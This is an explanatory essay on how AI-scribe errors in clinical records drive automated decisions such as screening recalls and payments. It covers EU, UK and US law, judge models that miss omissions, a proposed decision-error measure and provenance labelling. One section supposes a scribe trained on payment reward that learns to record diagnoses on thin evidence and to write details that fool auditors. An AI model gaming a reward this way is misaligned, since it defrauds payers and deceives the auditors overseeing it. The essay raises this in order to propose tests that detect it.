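SCHUFA sells banks and other firms a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU court for a ruling.

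The dispute concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on health data need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

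The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automatic. To establish a significant effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A score with such a "determining role" was therefore a decision. As the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, this makes a score's legal status depend on how banks behave. If banks often overrode the score, the same calculation would presumably not be a decision.

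The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

A later case, C-203/22, dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automatic credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but can keep the algorithm private. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator weighs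 the competing interests.

### Is a generated record like a credit score?

Suppose Carol Dunn, the invented patient with the false diabetes code, lived in an EU country with a recall system like England's. Her lawyer could argue that the code determined the result even more completely than SCHUFA's score did, because a bank can lend to someone with a low score, but the recall system invites everyone who has the code and meets the other conditions. The gap in protection would also be similar. The screening service could tell Carol that her record contains a diabetes code, but not why, because it never received the note. Her GP practice could reply that it only keeps records and doesn't run the screening programme.

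The practice's lawyer would answer that a note is evidence rather than a decision. A bank's software may refuse a loan because of the salary on a payslip, but nobody would call the payslip a decision. If every fact that determines a rule's result were a decision, typing in a date of birth would be one. SCHUFA was also profiling people, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their health or finances, whereas a scribe that writes down a doctor's diagnosis doesn't evaluate the patient.

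The practice has the better argument if the note is accurate. If the doctor said "it could be diabetes" and the model wrote "type 2 diabetes", that overcall is harder to defend as mere evidence, because the conclusion about Carol's health came from software. Still, it would be strange for a note's legal status to depend on whether it contains a mistake, since nobody knows that when the recall system reads the code. It may make more sense to look at what the tool is for. A coding tool that infers a diagnosis from a note and files the code without review does much the same job as SCHUFA, unlike a scribe that drafts a note for a doctor to correct.

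No court appears to have decided whether a generated record can be an automated decision in this sense. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection authority argued on the day of the judgment that the court's reasoning affects AI systems that do preparatory work for other people's decisions. That is a regulator's opinion, and a clinical note is a less obvious example than a score, because doctors write notes mainly to care for the patient.

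Whichever side is right, the GDPR requires Carol's personal data to be accurate and lets her demand a correction. But she would first have to find the error, whereas Article 22 would require the organisation to have safeguards in place before she complained.

### Britain's new rules

British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them because it came after the UK left the EU. On February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive. The London patient's 2025 invitation therefore falls under the old law.

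The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). This may make it easier for lenders to automate their decisions. But the new law still restricts significant automated decisions that rely even partly on health data, such as medical records. These decisions need explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with either a contract or a legal basis.

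The restriction applies only if the software makes a "decision". Under the regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision must involve some evaluation of personal information, and applying a simple rule that a human has already set doesn't count. This interpretation could exclude most recall systems. The guidance gives the example of a business that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. The people who chose the cards made the decision, and the software only applies it.

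GP2DRS, the eye screening extract, looks a lot like the card reader because people chose its conditions in advance. QRISK3, the heart attack and stroke score, looks more like SCHUFA's score, but a GP discusses the result before prescribing anything.

If a generated record is only evidence and the recall rule is only a human instruction, nobody has made an automated decision about Carol. The law on automated decisions would then apply neither to the language model's diagnosis nor to the letter the software sent. The EU court refused to accept a similar gap in SCHUFA's case.

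Even if the invitation is a decision, it may not be a significant one, since a needless letter does little harm. Failing to invite someone who needs screening is more serious, and the ICO lists access to medical interventions among the effects that can be significant. It advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't tell in advance who will be seriously affected. But a patient whose code is missing never enters the extract, so it is hard even to identify when the software decided anything about them.

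### Can sign-off supply the human involvement?

Under the new British law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the ICO's draft, the person involved should review the decision, understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. This has to happen for every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. If an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, the manager has made the decision.

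A GP who signs Carol's note, by contrast, reviews a description of the consultation and may never see the invitation or know when the system sent it. Under the draft guidance, the rules still apply where a person only enters the data and the system then decides. Signing the note is close to data entry in this respect, however carefully the GP reads it. The screening staff don't review the decision either, since they don't check individual diagnoses.

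A GP who deliberately diagnoses diabetes knows that eye screening will follow, and may even tell the patient to expect the letter. The GP has in effect decided that the patient should be screened, and the software only sends the letter. This reasoning doesn't apply if a model added the diagnosis and a hurried GP failed to notice it, or if the GP couldn't foresee the consequence, such as a change in a risk score at another organisation.

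The effect of sign-off also depends on which step counts as the decision. If the record is the decision, as Carol's lawyer argued, a careful review by the GP probably counts as human involvement, and the rules on automated decisions no longer apply. If the invitation is the decision, the same review happened too early to count. Carol would do best to argue the second, but she would have to show that applying a fixed rule can count as making a decision.

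A review after a complaint doesn't turn the original automated decision into a human one. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this kind of review human intervention, which people have a right to after an automated decision about them. For example, a nurse who looks into a mistaken invitation is correcting the result of an automated decision.

All of this guidance is still provisional. It will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). On November 13, 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

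### Which tools are medical devices

Regulators can also act earlier by testing the tool that writes the record. Annie, the summariser in the London case, was registered as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, which Nolan notes also includes bandages and examination lights. Manufacturers themselves declare that a Class I device meets the rules, while a Class IIa device needs a certificate from an independent approved body. Nolan also reports that a clinician should review the output of Class I tools before it enters the record. The NHS's account of the London case mentions only a medical summariser.

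Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that a tool that summarises text does more than record it, and so has the purpose of a medical device. He thought many products registered in Class I should be in Class IIa. Anima was among the companies seeking the higher class in July 2025.

A year later, the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Britain, took the opposite position. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on July 29, a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a letter, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The NHS had been stricter in October 2025, when it required suppliers to have Class I status to join its register of scribes, according to the NHS's *Latest news* page on digital regulation. TORTUS,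 a British scribe company, obtained what it calls the first British Class IIa certificate for a scribe on June 24, 2026, five weeks before the MHRA announced that many scribes need no certificate.

Under the guidance, whether a tool counts as a device depends on its maker's intended purpose, including how the maker advertises it. A plain summariser becomes a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A tool that saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review is also a device. A coding tool is exempt if it matches codes to conditions that someone mentioned explicitly. One designed to infer diabetes from a mention of metformin would not fit that exemption. In Carol's case, that inference would have been wrong, because the metformin was her husband's. A device that estimates the probability of a disease belongs in Class IIa if doctors are meant to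 rely on the estimate when choosing treatment.

The MHRA expects makers to reduce the risk of hallucinations, but says unintended outputs don't in themselves create a new intended purpose. So a scribe that sometimes invents diabetes can remain outside the device rules, while one that openly suggests diabetes as a possibility is inside them. This makes some sense, since doctors are more likely to rely on a suggestion that the maker promotes, but a recall system handles intended and accidental diagnoses the same way.

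The RCP, which represents hospital physicians, objected that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. Doctors and patient advocates also complained that the guidance relies on clinicians to judge the accuracy of tools they aren't trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. By August, 27 different scribes were in use in the NHS in England, Stanciuc reports. NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users remain responsible for checking and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care.

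The exemption therefore depends on the same sign-off that data protection law probably wouldn't accept as human involvement in a later decision. The guidance doesn't settle Annie's status, because Annie reads documents rather than listening to consultations, but the same reasoning could exempt a document summariser.

The position may change. In September 2026, a national commission recommended staged approval for new AI models and continuous monitoring of AI medical devices, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government has yet to respond in full, and the monitoring would not cover scribes that aren't medical devices. The health service's safety investigators have opened a separate inquiry into scribes in hospitals, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*.

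### False claims and coverage decisions in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its most relevant rules deal with false claims for public money and with insurers that refuse to cover treatment.

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the federal government, or causes someone else to, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what the defendant actually believed when submitting the claim.

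A Medicare Advantage plan is an obvious target under the Act if it reports diabetes knowing that nothing in the patient's record supports the diagnosis. Walter's false diabetes code would be harder to challenge because a signed note supports it. The government or a whistleblower would have to show that someone knew the diagnosis was false or ignored a serious risk that it was. If a clinic's own audit found that its scribe often turned "possible" into a firm diagnosis, and the clinic kept billing without fixing the problem, that would be strong evidence. Medicare providers must also generally return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, and can become liable under the Act if they knowingly keep it.

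This gives clinics some reason not to check for errors. A clinic that finds errors must act on them, while one that has never had reason to suspect its scribe can say that it made an honest mistake. Deliberately avoiding the check is no defence, but it is difficult to prove that a clinic did so.

The rules on health coverage require a human to make or review the decision before it takes effect. A Medicare Advantage plan must have a physician or another suitable health professional review a case before it refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, and must consider the patient's individual circumstances. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed clinician to make that decision.

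Neither rule stops software from approving treatment. The rules also don't normally cover downcoding, because the visit has already happened and the insurer is disputing its complexity, not whether the patient needed it.

| Automatic decision | False Claims Act | Human required beforehand by these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare pays a claim with a false diagnosis | Applies if someone acted knowingly | No |
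| A false code raises a Medicare Advantage payment | Applies if someone acted knowingly | No |
| A private insurer pays more because of a false D62 code | Generally doesn't apply, as no federal money is involved | No |
| An insurer lowers the level of a visit | Doesn't normally apply | Usually not |
| A Medicare Advantage plan refuses treatment as unnecessary | Doesn't normally apply | Yes |

Even where the law requires a person to be involved, that person may have only an AI-written record to go on. If an AI scribe left out the failed treatments that justify an expensive drug, a physician at the insurer could read the whole note, follow every rule and still refuse to cover the drug.

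## How to evaluate a model whose reader is another system

An insurer's physician can't see that a scribe left out a failed treatment, and the software that checks AI-written notes often misses the omission too. The usual check is a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and grades the note. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges. In the studies that also included human experts, the judges often agreed with them moderately or strongly, though agreement varied widely between tasks.

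An LLM judge can agree with experts about a note's overall quality and still be poor at finding one kind of error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges separately on omissions and false content.

### Judges that overlook missing facts

The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing a single error. They removed a fact established in the consultation from 298 of the copies, and added or altered a fact in the other 202.

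Even finding accurate notes was hard. Two public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, which researchers commonly treat as the correct answer. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The team therefore had one model list the facts in each transcript and other models check the list, then corrected the notes to match it.

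The team then tried eight versions of a judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no and others gave a score out of 10, either once or as an average of eight attempts. For each version, the team counted how often the flawed note scored below its clean twin, with a tie counting as half, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5.

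The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, with the lowest score no better than chance. Two of the versions showed the same gap when the team switched to a judge from Google's Gemini family.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. The version that did best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two others flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

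Rewording the instructions helped little. The instructions for the judge that Fox's company uses in its own product included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it didn't help. When the team told the judge to report omissions instead, it flagged 25.6% of the notes that had one, up from 16.4%, but it still wrongly flagged 12.1% of clean notes. In a smaller test, letting a judge reason at length before answering raised one version's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on false content also rose, so the gap between the two scores remained.

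This is probably because the judge can look up an invented allergy in the transcript but has nothing to look up when an allergy is missing. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed most of the errors but caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

A vendor that uses a judge's scores to improve its scribe could therefore remove invented details but leave omissions in place. Omissions are worse for a recall system, because a patient who gets no letter has nothing to question.

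### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with many narrow ones. In their first method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model drops weak or duplicate entries, leaving about 38 facts, and grades those by importance. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

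The second method does all this in a single request. An automatic optimiser wrote the prompt, which tells the model to list the facts before checking them. The prompt worked well only after the team gave the model room to reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | What a reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges on omissions | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
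| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its importance |
| Single request that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, close to the share in the scribe audit. At these rates, the fact-by-fact method would correctly flag about 37 notes and wrongly flag 23. The single request would correctly flag about 55 and wrongly flag 53. Even the single request would miss nearly 100 of the 150. The fact-by-fact method cost $0.45 a note, compared with less than $0.05 for the single request, but it identifies the missing fact, and a clinician can act much faster on "penicillin allergy missing" than on a score of 9 out of 10.

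These rates also come from notes that the team had repaired and then damaged in one place. On 261 notes by commercial scribes, the single request flagged 85.1% of those with a known omission and 44.2% of those without one. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions, because the audit that supplied the answers was strict. After the team reset the threshold for these notes, the request caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital would have to reset the threshold for its own notes before relying on either method.

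How the software combines the answers also matters. The team first averaged them to get the share of facts that each note contained. Clean notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. In a smaller test at the same false-alarm rate, the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same answers.

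Both methods nearly always failed when the fact survived elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the fact-by-fact method flagged none and the single request flagged four. The surviving mention was usually under a different heading. For instance, a fact might be missing from the examination but still appear in the doctor's reasoning, so a coding tool that uses only one section could miss it. The benchmark also had no structured fields, such as a coded list of allergies or problems. Most recall and payment systems use those fields, so a better method for evaluating prose would still not test their decisions.

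### Counting wrong decisions

In their editorial *AI Scribes: Are We Measuring What Matters?*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) called for systematic measurement of the harm that AI scribes do. They point out that a scribe determines what goes into the record and how it is structured, and so affects what other systems "will see and act on". Sorin and Klang want errors tracked after the record is signed. Each time information is reused, they would check whether it was complete and correct, whether anyone had corrected it, and whether it affected care.

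Neither article gives a formula. The measure and tests below are a proposal that builds on their argument, not an established method.

For each consultation i, let xᵢ be the correct record, which contains what the consultation established, and let rᵢ be the generated record. Let f be the rule that the consuming system applies. The decision error is then:

D = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × [f(rᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

N is the number of consultations. The bracket equals 1 if the two records lead to different decisions and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the harm the wrong decision causes, so a missed screening can count for more than a needless letter. If every weight is 1, D is the share of consultations in which the generated record led to the wrong decision.

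When the result is an amount of money, the difference f(rᵢ) − f(xᵢ) is more informative. Its average shows whether bills tend to be too high or too low, and the average of its absolute value shows how far off individual bills are.

The correct record has to come from the recording or transcript, because clinicians' own notes contain so many discrepancies. But reviewers need to agree only on the facts the rule uses. For eye screening, the only such fact is whether the doctor diagnosed diabetes.

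D measures how much the record contributes to a bad decision, so it doesn't show whether the rule behind the decision is good. Suppose an insurer's software cuts the payment for a complex visit because the final diagnosis was heartburn. A perfect note would lead to the same cut, so the cut would not count as an error in D.

### Five errors in one note, one in another

Suppose two scribes write up the visit of Carol Dunn, the invented patient in Leeds. The correct record lists possible diabetes, a pending blood test, some weight loss and a husband who takes metformin.

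The first scribe's note has five errors. It gives the wrong date for when the patient's thirst began, leaves out the hot weather, invents a throat examination, adds a dose for her husband's metformin and calls her a teacher. The second scribe's note has one error: it records "type 2 diabetes" where the GP said it could be diabetes. Staff code each note exactly as written.

| Automatic decision | Correct record | Note with five errors | Note with one error |
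|---|---|---|---|
| Invite Carol to diabetic eye screening | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt the GP to offer a statin | No | No | Yes |
| Send a reminder if the blood test result doesn't arrive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge that counted mistakes would choose the second scribe, whose note has one error but leads to two wrong decisions, over the first, whose note has five errors but leads to none. The first note is still bad, and its invented examination could mislead the next doctor, so D can only supplement a check of the text.

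Over many patients, the better scribe can also depend on which system receives the notes. Suppose Scribe P and Scribe Q each write notes for the same 10,000 patients, of whom 700 have diabetes. Scribe P tends to leave diagnoses out, and Scribe Q tends to add them. All the figures are invented except the $1,740, the yearly value of Walter's false diabetes code in the Medicare Advantage example.

| | Scribe P | Scribe Q |
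|---|---|---|
| False diabetes codes | 5 | 60 |
| Missing diabetes codes | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong decisions, all with weight 1 | 35 | 63 |
| Total harm if a missed patient counts as 20 needless letters | 605 | 120 |
| Change in yearly payments at $1,740 a code | −$43,500 | +$99,180 |

For eye screening, D is 605 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0605, for Scribe P and 0.012 for Scribe Q, so a screening programme should strongly prefer Q, even though Q makes almost twice as many wrong decisions. An American payer would see choosing Q as the more expensive mistake.

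People will disagree about whether a missed patient is as bad as 20 needless letters, but they may not have to settle it. If one missed patient is as bad as w needless letters, the two scribes do equal harm when 5 + 30w = 60 + 3w, or when w is about 2. Anyone who thinks a missed patient is worse than two needless letters should choose Scribe Q for screening. An evaluator can publish that break-even point and let each programme decide whether its own value of w is higher or lower.

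### Replaying records through the real rule

The most direct test is to run the correct and generated versions of each record through a copy of the live software and compare the results. A hospital could do this with the records of a birth like Elena's, using its grouper, and see whether the payment changes. It should use the actual software because a written description may leave out a default value or a cap like the ones the Covid vaccination system applied to BMI.

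Replaying the record at several stages would also show where errors enter and where people catch them. The hospital could compare the scribe's draft, the signed note and the final codes with the correct record. If D falls between the draft and the signed note, sign-off is catching errors. If it then rises between the signed note and the codes, the coding tool or the coder is adding errors.

Serious decision errors may be rare, so a small test can miss them. If a test finds no errors in n notes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For example, if a test of 565 notes, the size of the scribe audit, found no false diabetes codes, the true rate could still be about one in 190 notes. A practice that files 2,000 documents a month would then file about ten false codes in that time.

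Testers can learn more from the same number of notes if they plant errors. They take a correct record, change one fact, run it through the rule and see whether the decision changes. Useful changes include removing "possible" from a diagnosis, listing a relative's illness as the patient's, recording a planned test as done, and moving a fact to the wrong section. The hospital experiment with planted overcalls worked this way, except that it ended with a summary instead of a decision.

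The results help decide which errors to fix. Suppose an AI scribe turns vague timings into exact dates in 80 of every 1,000 notes, but planting that error in a note never changes who gets an eye screening letter. The scribe records possible diabetes as definite diabetes in only three of every 1,000 notes, but planting that error changes the decision every time. Multiplying each error's frequency by its effect gives zero wrong letters per 1,000 notes from the dates and three from the diagnoses. This estimate assumes that errors don't interact, which may not hold in a note with several.

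Removing a fact from a record for a test takes care. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from 126 notes, and 55 of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Testers who delete "diabetes" from the problem list but miss it in a clinic letter may conclude that a rule handles omissions well when it only detected the other mention.

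#### False and missing actions

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish needless actions from missing ones. A scribe that never recorded diabetes would be correct for 93% of the 10,000 patients above, but it would remove all 700 people with diabetes from the screening list. Testers should report the two counts separately, each with the number of patients who could have had that error.

Scribe Q gave a false code to 0.65% of the 9,300 people without diabetes and missed 0.43% of the 700 who had it. The two rates are similar, so Q lengthens the screening list mainly because there are so many more people without diabetes. Scribe P missed 4.3% of the people with diabetes and gave a false code to only 0.05% of the others, so P itself tends to leave diagnoses out.

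To check whether chance could explain a change in the total, testers can subtract the number of missing actions from the number of false ones and divide by the square root of their sum. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Scribe Q gets 57/√63, or about 7.2, and Scribe P gets −25/√35, or about −4.2. The test is worth repeating for separate groups, such as patients who speak through an interpreter, because a scribe that leaves the overall total unchanged could still add diagnoses for one group and drop them for another.

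#### Testing again after a change

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest evaluating a scribe again when its vendor updates or retrains the underlying model. A change to the rule applied to the scribe's notes matters just as much. When Medicare dropped codes from its payment model, some errors stopped affecting payments, although the notes were no better.

The hospital can repeat these tests with fairly little work if it keeps a set of recordings and their correct records. It can run the new rule on the old notes if only the rule has changed, or generate new notes from the old recordings if only the scribe has.

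A hospital should withhold some of its test recordings from the vendor. When Fox and colleagues used an optimiser to improve part of their fact-checking method, the chosen version scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 consultations they had set aside. A vendor that tunes its scribe on a hospital's test set could likewise raise its score on that set without improving on other consultations.

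### When nobody will read the output

How a model behaves when its output goes straight into other software depends partly on what its developer trained it to do. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of the behaviour it wants from its models, a model in a chat can ask the user what an ambiguous request means. When software will use the output, the model should instead give exactly what the instructions ask for, in the exact format, and "proceed with fulfilling the request even if there is some ambiguity".

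The same goes for mistakes the model detects in its source. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks for small additions to code that also contains a likely bug. In a chat, the model should make the additions and point out the bug. If the instructions ask for the code alone, it should make the additions and leave the bug in without mentioning it.

Leaving out unexpected comments is sensible for most software, because a comment in the middle of a program can stop it from running. It is riskier in a medical record. The same practice could keep an AI scribe from flagging a contradiction between the patient's age and the date of an operation, and a GP may never look at that field again.

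Other parts of the document, however, call for caution. A model should avoid mistakes that would harm "any downstream actions", and if it isn't confident, it should look for more information, hedge or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should leave out uncertain details that aren't essential. If no acceptable answer fits the format, it should refuse in the way the format provides, or in plain text if the format provides none.

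These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision changed the guidance on false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, so the current wording may be more cautious. Models also don't always follow the document. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with it 87% of the time, though that figure isn't specific to automated use.

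In Carol's case, the guidance leaves a lot to whoever designs the form. If the scribe can only fill in a list of diagnosis codes, it can enter diabetes, which is false, or leave the list empty, which loses the GP's suspicion. The form has no place to record uncertainty. The model could break the format and explain the problem in words, and the receiving software would probably reject the record. That might be the best result available for Carol, since somebody would then have to look at it.

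### A field for doubt

A better form would let the model record the doubt in a way software can use. Each diagnosis could have a status, such as confirmed, suspected, ruled out, family history or unclear, and a link to the supporting words in the transcript. The eye screening rule could then invite people with a confirmed diagnosis and ignore Carol's suspected one until the blood test came back.

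The form also needs a value for "not established", because a recall rule would treat a blank as a no. Abstaining is safe only if the receiving system sends the case to a person.

A staff check takes time, and how much doubt justifies one depends on the decision. Suppose that a needless screening letter does 1 unit of harm, a missed patient does 20, and the time spent on a check counts as 0.5. If there is a 30% chance that a patient has diabetes, sending the letter has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, not sending it has an expected harm of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and a check counts as 0.5. A check is the best option whenever the chance is between 2.5% and 50%. Below that range it is better not to send the letter, and above it to send the letter without a check.

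For a payment or a statin prompt, the consequences of an error would be different, and so would the range. A scribe that had to record yes or no would apply one threshold to every later use of the record. If it instead records that the GP suspected diabetes, each receiving system can apply its own threshold. The GP's words are probably a safer basis for the status than a percentage from the model, which may sound more exact than it is.

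A status field fails if a later step discards it, as American inpatient coding would drop the word "suspected" from Elena's suspected anaemia. It also fails if the model marks everything as suspected to avoid errors. Testers should therefore count how often a model abstains or hedges as well as how often it is wrong. A model that sent every case to a person would have a D of zero but save no work.

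### Models tuned to capture paying codes

A developer could also make a scribe worse at this by training it on the wrong reward, such as payment. There is no public information on whether any vendor does so, but some already advertise higher revenue, and accepted claims would be an easy signal to train on.

A model could be trained with a reward equal to the amount a payer pays. Recording diabetes for a patient like Walter would then add $1,740 a year to the reward if the payer accepted the code. An audit that covered 1% of patients and took back only the $1,740 would lower the expected gain by about $17. The model would therefore learn to record diabetes on thin evidence, even if nobody told it to cheat, and to write the supporting details that auditors look for.

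The test for tilt would catch part of this if testers ran it separately for codes that raise payments and codes that don't. A scribe whose errors are unrelated to payment should add false diagnoses of both kinds. If it adds false diagnoses of diabetes and heart failure but hardly ever of osteoarthritis, which doesn't raise a Medicare Advantage payment, the difference needs an explanation. The comparison is fair only if the conditions are about equally easy to confuse with something else.

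A more direct test is to keep the recording the same and change the payment information given to the model. If the product gives the model a list of codes that pay, testers can swap some of them for codes that don't and generate the note again. The list has no bearing on what happened in the consultation, so the diagnoses shouldn't change more than they usually do between two attempts. This test wouldn't expose a preference that training has already fixed in the model. To detect that, testers could give the same recordings to versions of the model from before and after the revenue training.

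Extra revenue alone doesn't prove that a scribe has been tuned this way. Restoring Ruth's real lung disease to her note also increases revenue, and it lowers D.

### Systems the developer has never heard of

A developer might object that it can't test every system that will ever use a note, since a hospital may add a new risk score next year or send its records to a registry in another country. The model has even less information. According to OpenAI, a model built into another company's product has "no way of knowing" whether a separate end user exists.

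The objection is right that the exact value of D depends on the rule, but a developer can still put an upper limit on it. If a rule takes only certain fields from the record, and those fields are correct, the decision must be the same as with a fully correct record. The share of wrong decisions therefore can't be higher than the share of records with an error in those fields. For example, if a scribe gets diabetes status wrong in four of every 1,000 records, any rule that takes only diabetes status from the record, including one written later by someone else, can produce at most four wrong decisions per 1,000 records.

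A developer could publish error rates for the fields that software uses most, such as diagnoses, medicines, allergies, dates and whether a test took place. It should report false and missing entries separately. A hospital considering a new use for its notes could then check the error rates for the relevant fields before building anything.

The limit can be too loose for rules that search a year of records for a single mention, because it applies to each record separately. If each of a patient's ten notes has an independent 0.4% chance of a false diabetes entry, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 3.9%. The limit is also of little use when the receiving system is another language model, because such a model processes the whole text, and almost every note has an error somewhere.

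For those cases the hospital has to do the testing, since it knows which systems receive its notes and the developer doesn't. The hospital also needs the developer to warn it before the model changes. Otherwise, it may learn about an update only when its screening list or bills change.

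## What a consuming system should verify before it acts

An organisation that runs a recall, payment or scoring system can add its own checks without waiting for AI scribes to improve. The rule behind Carol Dunn's invitation checks whether she has a current diabetes code. It could also check what wrote the code and whether a blood result is consistent with it.

### Where each entry came from

The standards body HL7 publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as one diagnosis or one blood result. One type of resource, Provenance, points to another resource and lists who or what created it, when, and from which sources.

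HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires every entry that AI has produced or changed to carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which software can find in the same place in every resource. The guide also allows, but does not require, a Provenance resource that can record the AI system's name and version, its prompt, the data it received and the person who checked its output.

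If Annie suggested the code that probably led to the London invitation, an eye screening rule that held every new AI-labelled diagnosis for review would have held that code. Holding only unverified diagnoses would not have helped Carol, because her GP signed the note and would appear as the verifier.

The label alone is weaker still, because it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the entry or how much of it the AI wrote. The guide also relies on the software that produces an entry to label its use of AI, so an AI-written entry without the label looks human-written. HL7 defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data. As scribes and coding tools spread, nearly every entry could end up with the label, which would then be little help in telling entries apart.

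The standard is not finished. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a blog post announcing the vote on the guide, describes the standard as a common format for downstream systems as well as people. In August 2026 the editors were still working through ballot comments, and the largest open question was whether to require the label, according to Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026). The draft now requires the label, but still carries the notice "not an authorized publication". It doesn't yet cover two older HL7 formats, CDA and v2.

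The guide has at least one live installation. Malte Sussdorff, a German developer, uses it in two practices with about ten doctors and is adding an "AI assisted" marker that people can click to see an entry's history. None of the recall, billing or scoring systems in the earlier cases appears to read the label or the Provenance resource. The inputs to GP2DRS and to the American grouper don't include authorship, so Carol would still get her letter even if her practice labelled every entry perfectly.

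American rules have moved away from this kind of disclosure. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, has had to give users 31 facts about it, including its training data and known risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that the *HTI-5 Final Rule*, issued by ONC, the federal office for health IT, ends that requirement on December 28, 2026. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Some commenters replied that its real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. After the requirement ends, a hospital that wants to know how a risk score handles AI-written entries will have to ask for that information in its contract.

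### The words behind a code

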